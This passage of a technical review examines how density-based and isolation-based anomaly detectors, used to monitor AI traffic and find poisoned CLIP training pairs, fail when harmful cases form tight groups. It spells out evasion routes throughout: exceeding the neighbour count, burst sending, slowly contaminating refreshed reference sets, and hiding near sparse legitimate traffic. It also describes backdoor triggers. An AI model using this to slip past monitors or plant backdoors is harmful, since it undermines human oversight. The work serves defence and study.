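If k is larger than m, each harmful case has to count some normal cases among its neighbours, and its k-distance jumps to about Δ. Because the reachability distance uses the neighbour's k-distance, even two harmful cases side by side are now Δ apart for the purpose of the score. Every harmful case therefore has a density of 1/Δ, while the normal neighbours keep a density of 1/c. Of the k neighbours, m are harmful and contribute a ratio of 1, and the other k − m are normal and contribute Δ/c. The average is

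LOF = m/k + (1 − m/k)(Δ/c)

For a harmful group of 25, the formula gives these scores:

| k | LOF when Δ/c = 5 | LOF when Δ/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 250 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Raising k just past the threshold barely helps, because at k = 26 nearly all the neighbours are still harmful, and a score of 1.15 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation among normal cases. If the operator flags cases with a LOF above some cutoff t, rearranging the formula shows that k must exceed m(Δ/c − 1)/(Δ/c − t) to flag the harmful cases. With a cutoff of 1.5, k must be at least 29 when Δ/c is 5 and more than 50 when it is 2. No k is large enough when Δ/c is 1.5 or less.

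The lemma is approximate because it uses average distances, whereas an exact calculation would average the ratios. It also counts a case among its own neighbours. The original definition does not, so a member of the group has only m − 1 harmful neighbours and scores begin to rise at k = m. This is why k = 2 exposed the pair 8.2 and 8.3. The difference is negligible for large groups.

Ding and colleagues assume that harmful cases have the same spacing as normal ones, but the harmful group's own spacing does not affect the result. Below the threshold, evenly spaced cases score about 1 whatever their spacing. Above it, Δ replaces every distance within the group. An attacker therefore gains little against LOF by packing cases more tightly, but gains a lot by adding cases.

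A ratio of 5 is optimistic for data with many dimensions. Suppose normal data has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and an equally wide harmful group is centred 15 standard deviations away. Two normal cases are then typically √200, or 14.1, apart, and a harmful case and a normal one are typically √(200 + 225), or 20.6, apart, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. Nearest neighbours are closer in both comparisons, but the ratio stays near 1.5, so no choice of k would raise LOF much above that. In ten dimensions the same calculation gives a ratio of 3.5. How well LOF can work on embeddings therefore depends on how many directions the embeddings actually vary in.

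The ratio also depends on which normal data are nearby. Ding and colleagues prove that, for the same gap, a harmful group scores lower next to sparse normal data than next to dense normal data. Doubling c halves Δ/c, and once c is as large as Δ, the group scores 1 at every k. An attacker is therefore harder to detect near rare, varied legitimate traffic than near common, repetitive traffic.

### Several groups, and groups of copies

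Ding and colleagues show that when there are several harmful groups, k must exceed the size of the largest. If the groups have 10, 25 and 60 members, k must be above 60, and the total of 95 does not matter. This assumes that the nearest cases outside each group are normal. Harmful groups that lie close together count as one larger group.

An example from Breunig and colleagues shows how this can make k hard to choose. Their data contain clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. The 10 are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35, because the detector compares them with the cluster of 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of the 35 begin to include some of the 10, and the two clusters start to get similar scores. Neither stands out from the 500 until k reaches 45, their combined size. An operator who raised k from 20 to 40 to catch larger groups would therefore stop detecting the cluster of 10 without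 yet detecting the cluster of 35.

A detector can merge near-identical cases before scoring them, so that they no longer mask one another. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (Talagala, Hyndman and Smith-Miles, 2019) examines one such algorithm, HDoutliers. It gathers very close cases into small balls, keeps one representative of each ball, and scores each representative by its distance to the nearest other representative. This prevents masking when a harmful group fits into one ball, but if the group spreads over two adjacent balls, each representative has the other as a close neighbour, and the algorithm misses both.

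Merging can also cause swamping. One example from Talagala and colleagues has two normal classes of 1,000 points each and a single anomaly between them. One class is so compact that all its points fit into one ball. The ball's representative looks isolated, so the algorithm flags all 1,000 points as anomalous.

LOF is undefined for a case with at least k exact copies, because its reachability distances are all zero and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest requiring k neighbours at different locations. Identical prompts would then count only once, however many accounts sent them. The attacker could get around this by changing a few words in each prompt, if that is enough to move the embedding slightly.

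### The same limit in plain k-distance and DBSCAN

If a monitor uses the k-distance as its score, the threshold is in the same place but the change is abrupt. With 25 harmful cases at a spacing of 1 and a gap of 5, the k-distance of a harmful case is about 1 up to k = 24 and about 5 from k = 25. LOF rises slowly because, unlike the k-distance, it compares a harmful case with its neighbours, which are mostly harmful too.

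Below the threshold, however, plain k-distance can do worse than LOF. If harmful cases are closer together than normal ones, the AUC of k-distance falls towards 0%, whereas under the lemma's assumptions the AUC of LOF would fall only to chance (50%). An AUC far below 50% with k-distance and near 50% with LOF is therefore some evidence that the harmful cases are closer together than the normal ones.

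Talagala and colleagues' algorithm, *stray*, depends less on the exact choice of k. For each case, it computes the distances to the k nearest neighbours, finds the largest jump between consecutive distances, and uses the distance just after the jump as the score. For a member of the group of 25, the jump comes at the 25th neighbour, so the operator still has to choose a k of at least 25.

DBSCAN, a clustering method from 1996, has a limit of this kind in its definition of a cluster. The operator sets a radius and a minimum number of cases. A case with at least that many cases within the radius, counting itself, is a core point. The method joins neighbouring core points into clusters, adds any other cases within the radius of a core point, and labels the rest as noise. Suppose a monitor flags the noise, and 20 harmful cases all lie within one radius of each other with no normal case nearby.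 The monitor flags all of them if the minimum is 21, but none if it is 20, because they then form a cluster. Even then, DBSCAN lists the group as a separate cluster, so a reviewer who looks through the small clusters could still find it.

### What a large k costs

Setting k far above the size of any plausible attack is the obvious defence, but it makes the detector less local. Breunig and colleagues consider a lone outlier beside a small cluster. If the cluster has fewer than k members, the outlier and all the members are among one another's neighbours, so they get similar scores. Suppose 40 of a chatbot's conversations concern maritime insurance, and one conversation near them asks how to forge a policy. The forgery request may stand out with k = 20, but with k = 50 the detector compares all 41 conversations with traffic on other subjects and can no longer tell the request from the other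 40.

The 40 legitimate conversations may also cause false alarms, because the score doesn't measure harm. A legitimate group smaller than k gets a high LOF for the same reason as a harmful one. With k = 50 and Δ/c = 5, a legitimate group of 10 scores 4.2 and the harmful group of 25 scores 3, so any cutoff that catches the harmful group also flags the legitimate one. Ding and colleagues prove that small normal subgroups can score higher than larger groups of true outliers, and saw false alarms of this kind in simulations.

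A well-chosen k therefore separates groups by size. It must be well above the size of the largest harmful group and below the size of the smallest legitimate group that the operator does not want flagged. If the harmful group is larger than the legitimate one, no value of k meets both conditions. *Mass* (Ting, Tan and Liu, 2009) concludes more broadly that distance and density cannot accurately rank clustered anomalies. That is too strong for data in which every normal group is large, but it may be right for a service with many rare legitimate uses.

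Breunig and colleagues recommend computing LOF over a range of k and keeping the highest score for each case. The lower end of the range should be at least 10, to reduce random variation, and 10 to 20 worked well for most of their data. The upper end should be the largest number of close cases that the analyst would still regard as outliers. This avoids the problem in the example with 10, 35 and 500 points, because each case keeps its score from the k where it stands out most. Cases in small legitimate groups also keep their highest scores, so the method does not reduce false alarms.

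The number of neighbours a detector can handle is also limited in practice. If 1% of a million cases are harmful and form one group, that group has 10,000 members. The detector would have to handle more than 10,000 neighbours for each of the million cases, or over ten billion distances.

### Isolation forest and subsampling

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, uses random splits rather than distances or densities. Each tree in the forest divides the data in two at a random point between the lowest and highest values of a randomly chosen coordinate, then repeats this within each part until every case is alone. Unusual cases tend to need few splits, so the score is based on the average number of splits across many trees.

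Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derive the expected number exactly for data in one dimension. For values in ascending order, each gap between adjacent values contributes its length divided by the distance from the case to the far end of the gap:

h(xᵢ) = Σⱼ₌₂…ᵢ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁…ₙ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

In the ten-value example, it takes about 1.1 splits to isolate 8.2 if 8.3 is absent and 2.1 if it is present. Isolating the ordinary value 2.4 takes about 4.1, so one nearby value makes 8.2 harder to isolate but does not hide it. Masking increases gradually as the group grows.

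In a larger idealised example, 101 harmful cases lie in an evenly spaced row, very far from an evenly spaced row of 9,899 normal ones. Isolating the middle harmful case within its row takes about 9.0 splits on average, and isolating a normal case at the end of its row takes about 9.8. Each also needs about one more split to separate the two rows. The middle of the harmful group is therefore almost as hard to isolate as the edge of the normal data. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that in the limit of large samples the method fails to detect dense clusters of anomalies.

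Liu and colleagues counter this by growing each tree on a small random subsample, commonly of 256 cases. If 1% of the data are harmful, a subsample contains an average of 2.6 harmful cases. In the example above, the middle one of three harmful cases needs only 2 splits within its group, while a normal case at the end of its row needs 6.1. Subsampling leaves the harmful share unchanged but makes the group too small to hide its members well.

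Subsampling works for other detectors too. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) extends the one-dimensional formula to more dimensions with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. It also builds many trees on subsamples, typically of 256 cases, partly because tight clusters can cause masking. A subsample can be used to score cases outside it. When only 0.01% of the data are harmful, 97% of subsamples of this size contain no harmful cases, so a harmful case is compared almost entirely with harmless ones.

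A subsample can be too large or too small. *PIDForest* (2019) tests isolation forest on 1,000 points in ten dimensions, with an anomaly that appears many times. Isolation forest detects the anomaly with small subsamples, but has more trouble isolating it as the subsample grows. Subsamples that are too small spread out the normal data. Cutting 10,000 cases to 256 multiplies the distance between normal neighbours by about 6 in two dimensions and by 1.4 in ten. A Δ/c of 5 would fall to 0.8 in two dimensions, which removes the contrast that LOF relies on, but only to 3.5 in ten.

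Thinning also helps little when the harmful group makes up a large share of the data. At 10%, a subsample of 256 still contains about 26 harmful cases, enough to mask one another from LOF with k = 20. Zheng and colleagues find that isolation forest is less sensitive than nearest-neighbour distance to anomalies in the middle of the data, so it may be a poor choice for harmful groups that lie between several normal activities.

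### Fixed and refreshed reference sets

All these detectors suffer from masking because harmful cases count as each other's neighbours. A fixed trusted reference set prevents this if the monitor draws neighbours only from that set. The lemma's formula still applies, but m is now the number of harmful cases in the reference set rather than in the traffic. If the reference set contains no harmful cases, LOF equals Δ/c for every k, however many prompts an attacker sends.

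Even a clean reference does not help if the embedding places harmful cases among normal ones, because Δ/c is then about 1. Sometimes no clean reference exists. For example, Talagala, Hyndman and colleagues (2019) had no training data known to be free of faults when they looked for faulty readings from sensors in two Australian rivers (*A feature-based framework for detecting technical outliers in water-quality data*).

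Masking can return when the operator refreshes the reference from live traffic. Suppose 1% of live traffic is harmful, Δ/c is 5 and k is 50. A new reference of 10,000 randomly chosen cases contains about 100 harmful ones, so further harmful cases score 1. With a reference of 1,000, which contains about 10 harmful cases, further harmful cases score 4.2. A small reference is safer in this respect, although it describes rare legitimate uses less well.

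A few harmful cases in the reference have a limited effect on the score. With two of them and k = 50, it is still 4.8. Pelletier similarly finds that isolation forest tolerates training data sparsely contaminated by anomalies. The danger is that harmful cases accumulate. If five a week enter a reference that never discards anything, there are 50 after ten weeks, and with k = 50 the score no longer reveals the group.

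The operator can leave flagged cases out of each refresh, which keeps any group that already scores above the cutoff out of the reference. This does not stop the gradual attack on self-adjusting detectors that Zohrevand and Glässer describe. It also excludes legitimate new uses, so the monitor keeps flagging them after every refresh. The density score cannot distinguish harmless groups from harmful ones, so someone has to decide which flagged groups are harmless before they enter the reference.

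### A count instead of a share

A breakdown point is a share of the data, so a robust estimator that withstands 25% contamination can withstand 250 bad cases among 1,000, or 250,000 among a million. For LOF with a fixed k, masking depends instead on the number of harmful cases. With k = 20, each member of a tight group of 21 harmful cases can have the other 20 as its nearest neighbours, so the group hides whether the data set has 1,000 cases or a million. The group is 2.1% of the smaller data set and 0.0021% of the larger. LOF's masking breakdown point is therefore about k/n for a data set of n cases, which tends to zero as n grows.

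This is awkward for large training sets. The roughly 230 poisoned pairs in the earlier CLIP example are far too small a share of the data to affect a robust estimate of the centre, but if they form one tight group, k has to be well above 230 for the detector to flag them.

LOF can also do better than the classical Mahalanobis distance. When ten of 50 cases are harmful and tightly grouped, they make up 20% of the data, which is enough for the Mahalanobis distance to miss them however far away they are. LOF with k = 20 gives them a score of 3 if Δ/c is 5.

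If an operator subsamples the data, whether a group hides depends on its share of the data rather than its number of cases. With k = 10 and subsamples of 256 cases, a group typically hides once it makes up more than about 4% of the full data set. Making k a fixed percentage of the data has a similar effect but requires far more computation.

The length of the monitoring window matters for the same reason. A campaign that sends ten similar messages an hour forms a group of 10 in an hourly batch and 240 in a daily one. With k = 20, LOF could detect it in the hourly batch but not in the daily one. But shorter windows contain fewer normal cases, so c is larger and the score of a visible group is lower. Shorter windows also don't help against an operation that sends its messages in one burst.

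## Simulations and benchmarks with grouped outliers

Simulations can test for masking directly, because the experimenter can change the size or tightness of a group and see how the scores change. However, these groups are built to fit the definition, and none of these studies use data on AI models' behaviour, so we can't use the results to estimate how often real harmful cases form such groups.

### Two populations with grouped or scattered outliers

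Ding and colleagues tested LOF and isolation forest on simulated data. Each data set had two populations of 1,000 cases, and 5% or 10% of each population were outliers. Every case had 15 features: five that differed between the populations, five that differed between outliers and normal cases, and five that were noise. On the five outlier features, normal cases had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Grouped outliers had a mean of 3 on all five, while scattered outliers had 3 to 15 times the normal variance on a random selection of them.

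In one test, Ding and colleagues randomly deleted up to 80% of the cases in one population. LOF then flagged fewer cases in the thinned population, because its grouped outliers stood out less against sparse normal data. The test fixed the number of flags at the true number of outliers, so LOF raised more false alarms in the other population. Isolation forest, by contrast, kept catching the outliers in the thinned population but also flagged many normal cases there. Its overall AUC fell further than LOF's.

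The outlier group in the thinned population became harder to detect with LOF, even though it shrank from 100 members to 24. This is consistent with the lemma, because the score depends on the ratio of the gap to the normal spacing (Δ/c) as well as on group size. In this design, two normal cases from one population are typically √30 (about 5.5) apart, and a grouped outlier is typically √75 (about 8.7) from a normal case. The ratio is only about 1.6 before any thinning, so even a small increase in the normal spacing matters.

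These results show LOF at its best, because Ding and colleagues chose the k with the highest AUC on the true labels, which a real monitor lacks. They say they searched from 10 to 250 in steps of ten, but the values they list for the thinning test include 237 and 227, and all but one equal the total number of outliers plus 40. With 100 grouped outliers in each population, k was 240. In another test they moved the outliers from a mean of 3 to a mean of 10, which raises the ratio to about 4.2, and the best k fell to 120. This fits the lemma, which requires k to be only slightly above the group's size when the group is distant, but much larger when it is nearer. In some tests with scattered outliers, the best k was between 10 and 40.

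In a further test that comes closer to isolating masking, Ding and colleagues deleted outliers from one population but kept all the normal cases. LOF then missed slightly more of the grouped outliers in the other, unchanged population. This effect disappeared when the outliers were scattered. LOF probably missed more grouped outliers because k fell from 239 to 160 along with the total number of outliers, while the untouched group kept its 100 members. The share of normal cases among each member's neighbours would then fall from about 58% to 38%. Isolation forest was not affected, because a single split can separate a whole group from the rest.

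The large k also had a drawback. When Ding and colleagues added some features of one population to as many as 40% of the other, the altered population split into many small harmless subgroups. LOF with k = 240 flagged more and more of these subgroups and eventually flagged nobody in the unaltered population.

Grouped outliers were sometimes easier to find than scattered ones. When Ding and colleagues widened the spread of one population, LOF, isolation forest and two neural-network detectors stayed accurate on grouped outliers but lost accuracy on scattered ones. But the grouped outliers in this test had a mean of 10, while the scattered ones were centred on the normal data, so distance may explain the difference just as well as grouping.

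### Guessing how many outliers there are

Choosing k amounts to guessing the size of the largest harmful group, and classical tests require a similar guess. In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 values, with normal values drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. They drew 2,000 samples for each of three scenarios: one outlier near 8, five outliers dispersed above 3, and five outliers clustered near 8. They then applied block tests, which flag either all of the r largest values or none of them, with r from 1 to 10.

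A rough calculation shows why guessing too few outliers leads to masking. One of the tests takes the r largest values, where r is the guessed number of outliers, and divides the sum of this block by the sum of all the values. With a single outlier of 8, the largest value makes up 8/37 of the total, or about 22%, which is above the cutoff of about 18% for r = 1. With five outliers of 8, the largest value makes up only 8/65, or about 12%, so the test misses it. If r is 5, the block makes up 62% of the total, compared with an average of about 45% in a sample without outliers.

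In the simulations with packed outliers, tests that add up the whole block overcame masking at smaller values of r than tests that use only the largest value. Leaving the most extreme values out of the denominator also helped. When r was too large, the tests flagged ordinary values along with the outliers, even when there was only one outlier. The detection rate fell slowly as r passed the true number of outliers, so an analyst can't find that number by looking for the r with the strongest result.

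Wheatley and Sornette also compared procedures that don't need the exact number of outliers. An inward procedure tests the largest value first and works down until a value looks ordinary. An outward procedure starts from the tenth-largest value and works up to the largest. A mixture model fits an exponential distribution to the ordinary values and a bell curve to the outliers, so it looks for a compact group directly. The table shows how often each method reported outliers in 5,000 samples of 50 values.

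| Method | No outliers | One outlier | Five packed outliers | Five dispersed outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inward procedure | 10% | 64% | 4% | 95% |
| Outward procedure | 11% | 30% | 91% | 96% |
| Mixture model | 14% | 9% | 95% | 63% |
| Block test given the true number | 10% | 69% | 38% | 98% |

The inward procedure reported outliers less often when five were packed together than when there were none. Masking explains only part of this, because the packed outliers were also less extreme than the dispersed ones. The packed outliers lay near 5, while the largest of the 45 normal values averages about 4.4. The dispersed outliers lay above the largest normal value by 5 on average. The packed outliers' closeness to the normal values also explains why the block test found them in only 38% of samples, even though it was given the correct number of outliers.

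The mixture model found the packed group in 95% of samples but a lone outlier in only 9%. It found the group more often because five nearly equal values that high are unusual, even if none is extreme alone. Chen and colleagues' clustering defence against backdoors relies on the same principle.

### Grouped anomalies in benchmarks

Benchmarks compare many detectors on many data sets, but few control how the anomalies are grouped. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 30 detectors on 57 data sets and also made four types of synthetic anomaly. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to the normal cases of a real data set and sampled new normal cases from the mixture. To make clustered anomalies, they multiplied the mean of the normal data by five and sampled from the shifted mixture. They spread global anomalies evenly over a range slightly wider than that of the normal data.

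None of the 14 unsupervised detectors in ADBench was statistically better than the others overall, but their performance depended on the type of anomaly. According to *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), neighbour-based and local-density methods worked well for local anomalies in the benchmark, while methods based on projections and variance identified clustered ones more reliably. This agrees with the theory, since a distant group inflates the variance even when its points hide one another from neighbour-based scores.

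*Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023) reports results for one density-based detector under the same protocol. Its AUC averaged 86% for clustered anomalies and 99% for global ones, and was lower for clustered anomalies on all 16 data sets listed. The drop ranged from less than one percentage point on the Letter data set to more than 50 on Yeast, where the AUC for clustered anomalies was 46%. Masking may not have caused the worst results. Multiplying a mean by five moves a group far only if the mean is far from zero, so some of the clustered anomalies may have been close to the normal data.

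Another ADBench test copies each anomaly up to six times. This is a purer test of masking because it changes the number of similar cases without changing their position. Bouman and colleagues removed all duplicates from their benchmark of 32 detectors on 52 real data sets because many detectors can't handle them. They deleted more than 345,000 from one data set, http. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it also removes the most extreme form of grouping.

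Bouman and colleagues rank detectors separately on "local" and "global" data sets, which they identified from the pattern of results. They do not rank them separately on isolated and clustered anomalies, because little is known about which types common data sets contain. Overall, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour had an average AUC of 77%, isolation forest 76% and LOF 63%. Taking each case's highest LOF over a range of k, as Breunig and colleagues recommend, raised LOF's average to 66%.

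In an earlier benchmark, LOF was among the best detectors. Bouman and colleagues suggest that its data sets contained few anomalies, so LOF suffered less from masking or swamping. They also found that LOF did much better on local data sets (average AUC 71%) than on global ones (60%), which explains part of the disagreement between the benchmarks without involving masking.

The results do not suggest that tight groups are common in these data. Bouman and colleagues used k from 5 to 30 for both LOF and plain k-distance, and 44 of the 52 data sets contain more than 30 anomalies. If those anomalies usually formed one tight group, k-distance should have failed too, yet its average AUC on the global data sets was 78.5%. Loose groups would fit the results better, because k-distance gives high scores to anomalies that are far apart and evenly spaced, while LOF compares each one with neighbours that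 are just as isolated and gives it a score near 1.

### Scoring groups as well as individual cases

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers*, propose a detector that scores small groups and individual cases separately, then combines the results. It works as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases that are each among the other's r nearest neighbours. Increase r until every case has such a partner, or until the number without one stops changing. The user does not choose k.
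2. Start a subset from the densest case and add its partners, then their partners, until the subset has about √n members (for n cases in total) or no partners remain. Repeat with the densest case left over.
3. Score each case within its subset by how far its density falls below the highest density there.
4. Measure the link between two subsets by counting the partner pairs that connect them and dividing by the distance between their centres. A subset with weak links to all others gets a high score, on a scale from 0 to 1.
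5. If S is the subset's score and L is the case's own, the combined score is S + S × L. Add up the results over 60 random samples, each containing 80% of the data.

In a data set of 1,000 cases, each subset holds about 32 cases. A distant harmful group of 25 therefore fits into one subset with few or no links to the rest, so all its members get high scores no matter how tightly they group. Subsets inside a large normal activity have many links and get low scores.

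Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated data sets whose only outliers were grouped. These are the AUCs for their method and four of the eight they compared it with:

| Detector | Two groups of 100 among 1,000 normal cases | Two groups of 26 among 266 normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical reference sets | 83% | 92% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 55% |
| LOF | 49% | 59% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 13% | 82% |
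| Cluster-based LOF | 24% | 8% |

The results for the groups of 100 match what theory predicts for strong masking. Nearest-neighbour distance ranked the outliers as more ordinary than most normal cases, and LOF did no better than chance. An automatic procedure chose k for both methods. Nearest-neighbour distance did much better on the groups of 26, which would make sense if k exceeded 26 but not 100, although the normal data also had a different shape, which may also explain the difference.

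Cluster-based LOF did worst on average, even though it looks for small clusters. It divides clusters into large and small, and measures how far members of small clusters are from the nearest large one. If it classifies a harmful group as large, the group's members look normal because they are close to their own centre. This is probably what happened here. Looking for groups therefore doesn't help if the rule for deciding which ones are suspicious is wrong.

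On 20 real data sets, the new method had an average rank of 2.5 among nine detectors, and the next best had 4.0. Most of the gain came from scoring the subsets. The subset score alone had an average AUC of 78%, compared with 62% for the score within subsets and 81% for the full method. The largest improvement was on images of handwritten digits with 150 outliers, some of them in compact groups. The method reached 98% on these images, compared with 39% for LOF and 71% for isolation forest. But Zhang and colleagues gave isolation forest only 10 trees, whereas Ding and colleagues used the standard 100, so the comparison may understate how well isolation forest can perform.

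The method still has a size limit. A group with many more than √n members splits into several subsets that link to one another, and these links are strong if the group is tight, because the formula for link strength has the distance between centres in its denominator. Unlike a fixed k, this limit grows with the data, reaching about 1,000 cases in a million. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that telling a harmful group from a small normal cluster is still an open problem when cluster sizes differ greatly.

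### Groups in image and text embeddings

The benchmark closest to an AI monitor uses embeddings of images and texts. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, score each case by how much removing it would reduce the data set's diversity. Their measure of diversity is roughly the number of distinct directions in which the embeddings point. It is 1 if all embeddings are identical and 50 if they are spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions.

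Pasarkar and Dieng prove that when groups occupy perpendicular directions, a group's average score depends on its share of the data divided by its internal diversity. The smaller this ratio, the more anomalous the group looks. If the normal data have a diversity of 50, a group of identical cases looks more anomalous than the normal data only while it makes up less than 1/51 of the total, or about 2%. For a group with a diversity of 5, the limit rises to about 9%. Tight grouping therefore helps a harmful group hide from this method too, but as with the Mahalanobis distance, this depends on the group's share of the data rather than its number of cases. A group of a few hundred among millions would stand out if it had a direction of its own.

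Pasarkar and Dieng report that their method remained robust as the share of contaminating images grew, in tests on up to 100,000 photographs from ImageNet. They also compared twelve detectors on 148 data sets built with ADBench's protocol, in which one class is normal and the other classes make up 5% of the data. Their method had the best average rank, at 2.35, compared with 4.05 for nearest-neighbour distance, 6.25 for LOF and 9.20 for isolation forest.

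The choice of embedding had a large effect. On CIFAR10 photographs, LOF had an AUC of 70% and nearest-neighbour distance had 74% with embeddings from ResNet18, an older image network. With embeddings from a vision transformer, a newer design, nearest-neighbour distance rose to 86% while LOF fell to 52%. This may be because the transformer gathers each class into its own group, so that anomalies from the same class mask one another from LOF. Pasarkar and Dieng did not vary the number of anomalies per class in this comparison, so their results can't confirm this explanation. On film reviews from IMDb, all twelve detectors scored between 44% and 53% with either of two text embeddings. Since every detector failed, the embeddings probably did not separate the two kinds of review at all, in which case neither a larger k nor a search for groups would have helped.

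## Experiment: finding poisoned image-text pairs by local density

The image and text embeddings in those benchmarks came from models without backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the model trains on the poisoned examples, so training affects how tightly they group and how far they lie from clean data. Huang and colleagues tested neighbour-based detectors on CLIP models that they had backdoored. They also raised the poisoning rate until a detector failed, so their results can be checked against the rule that k must exceed the size of the harmful group.

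### How the experiment worked

The training data came from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a collection of about 3.3 million captioned web images, of which 2.3 million were still available. Huang and colleagues poisoned some of the pairs, trained CLIP on the result, and used the trained image encoder to embed the same images. The detectors then scored each image. This method needs no clean data or knowledge of the trigger, but it does need a model already trained on the poisoned data.

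*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual way of poisoning a pair. The attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a deer and replaces its caption with one about a cat. After training on enough such pairs, the model matches any picture with the trigger to captions about cats.

Huang and colleagues used several triggers, including a small patch, a pattern blended over the whole image, wavy stripes, slight warping and a photo filter called Nashville. Two other attacks used more than one trigger. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already fit the target caption, so no caption looks wrong.

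Comparing every image with every other would mean computing about 2.6 trillion distances. Huang and colleagues instead drew random batches of 2,048 images and compared each image only with the other 2,047 in its batch, which cuts the total to about 2.4 billion. They set k to 16. Processing a data set of this size takes less than 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors.

Besides plain k-distance, they tested three scores that use the same 16 neighbours. Simplified LOF leaves out the smoothing step of the original and divides the k-distance of a case q by that of each neighbour o, then takes the average:

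SLOF(q) = mean of k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

The next score estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), roughly the number of directions in which the data vary around a case. It uses the distances to the neighbours as fractions of the k-distance:

LID(q) = −1 / mean of log[dist(q, o) / k-dist(q)]

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) combines the two by raising each ratio in simplified LOF to the power of the neighbour's LID:

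DAO(q) = mean of [k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)]^LID(o)

The power converts a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. In ten dimensions, a region where all distances are 1.2 times as long is about six times as sparse, because 1.2 to the tenth power is 6.2.

### The main results

Poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, so simplified LOF and DAO detected most of the attacks accurately. Methods designed for classifiers trained with labels often failed on CLIP.

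The results were weaker for clean-label and multiple-trigger attacks when CLIP's image encoder was a vision transformer (ViT) instead of the older ResNet-50 design. Even on four single-trigger attacks against the ViT, DAO's AUC ranged from 84.5% to 96.1%.

In clean-label attacks, the altered images already resemble other images of the target, so a short distance between poisoned and clean data would explain the weaker results. Masking is less likely to explain the weaker results with multiple triggers. If each trigger forms its own group, each group is smaller than a single group of all the poisoned data would be. Ding and colleagues show that only the largest group matters for the choice of k, so several triggers should make masking less likely. The results may instead be weaker because the model learns each trigger less strongly.

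### Raising the poisoning rate

The poisoning-rate test comes closest to measuring masking directly. The expected number of poisoned pairs in a batch is the poisoning rate multiplied by 2,048. Under the k rule, simplified LOF should stop working once a poisoned image shares its batch with 16 or more other poisoned images.

| Poisoning rate | k | Poisoned pairs per batch | Prediction of the k rule | AUC of simplified LOF |
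|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | about 20 | mostly fails | 100% |
| 5% | 16 | about 102 | fails | 99.87% |
| 10% | 16 | about 205 | fails | 63% |
| 10% | 256 | about 205 | works | 99.99% |

The last two rows are good evidence of masking. They have the same poisoned pairs and poisoning rate, and differ only in k. With k = 16 the detector did little better than chance, while with k = 256 it ranked almost every poisoned image above almost every clean one. So the embedding separated the two kinds of image well, and the detector failed at k = 16 because it used too few neighbours.

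The success at k = 256 also agrees with the lemma. For each poisoned image, a batch of this kind contains about 204 other poisoned images, so at least about 50 of its 256 neighbours must be clean. If the gap between the groups is twice the normal spacing, the lemma gives a score of 1.2. This is only slightly above 1, but the AUC depends only on how the images are ranked, so the score is enough for a high AUC if clean images rarely score as high.

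Small legitimate groups should also have caused false alarms, because a k of 256 is an eighth of the batch and few subjects make up an eighth of a web collection. But an AUC of 99.99% means that clean images almost never ranked above poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have stood out more than rare but legitimate subjects did.

DAO has the same weakness as simplified LOF at k = 16, because a ratio of 1 raised to any power is still 1. But the power magnifies small differences, turning a ratio of 1.05 into 1.6 in ten dimensions, so DAO could keep some signal for longer.

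### Why the k rule predicted failure too early

The k rule was correct at 10% poisoning but wrong at 1% and 5%. Chance variation between batches explains little of the error. At 1%, only about one poisoned image in eight would share its batch with fewer than 16 other poisoned images. If the detector ranked those images perfectly and the rest at random, its AUC would be about 57%, not 100%.

The likely reason is that the poisoned images are more spread out than the lemma assumes. The lemma describes a compact group, in which every member is closer to all the other members than to any normal case. At a rate of 1%, a poisoned image has about 19 or 20 companions. For its 16 nearest neighbours all to be poisoned, at least 16 of these companions must be closer to it than the nearest of some 2,000 clean images. If even a few of the neighbours are clean, the score rises. Suppose the k-distance of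 a poisoned image is twice that of a clean one. With four clean neighbours out of 16, its simplified LOF is 12/16 + (4/16) × 2 = 1.25.

An idealised calculation shows how much depends on the spread. Assume that clean images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions, and that the centre of the poisoned images is 5 units from the centre of the clean ones:

| Standard deviation of the poisoned images | Typical distance between two poisoned images | Typical distance from a poisoned to a clean image |
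|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.8 | 11.3 | 13.7 |

With a standard deviation of 1.2, poisoned images are typically closer to clean images than to one another. Clean images are also far more numerous, so they make up most of a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours even at a poisoning rate of 10%. With a standard deviation of 0.8, nearly all of these neighbours are poisoned, and masking occurs. Complete masking therefore requires a group of harmful cases that is compact relative to its distance from normal data, as well as larger than k.

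This could explain the sudden drop between 5% and 10%. In ten dimensions, doubling the number of points in a region shortens the distances between neighbours by only about 7%, so the extra images alone would not make the group much tighter. But each poisoning rate also requires a new training run, and at higher rates more of the training images contain the trigger. The distances from poisoned images to their neighbours shrank as the rate rose, so training probably pulled the group together until it crowded clean images out of the 16 places.

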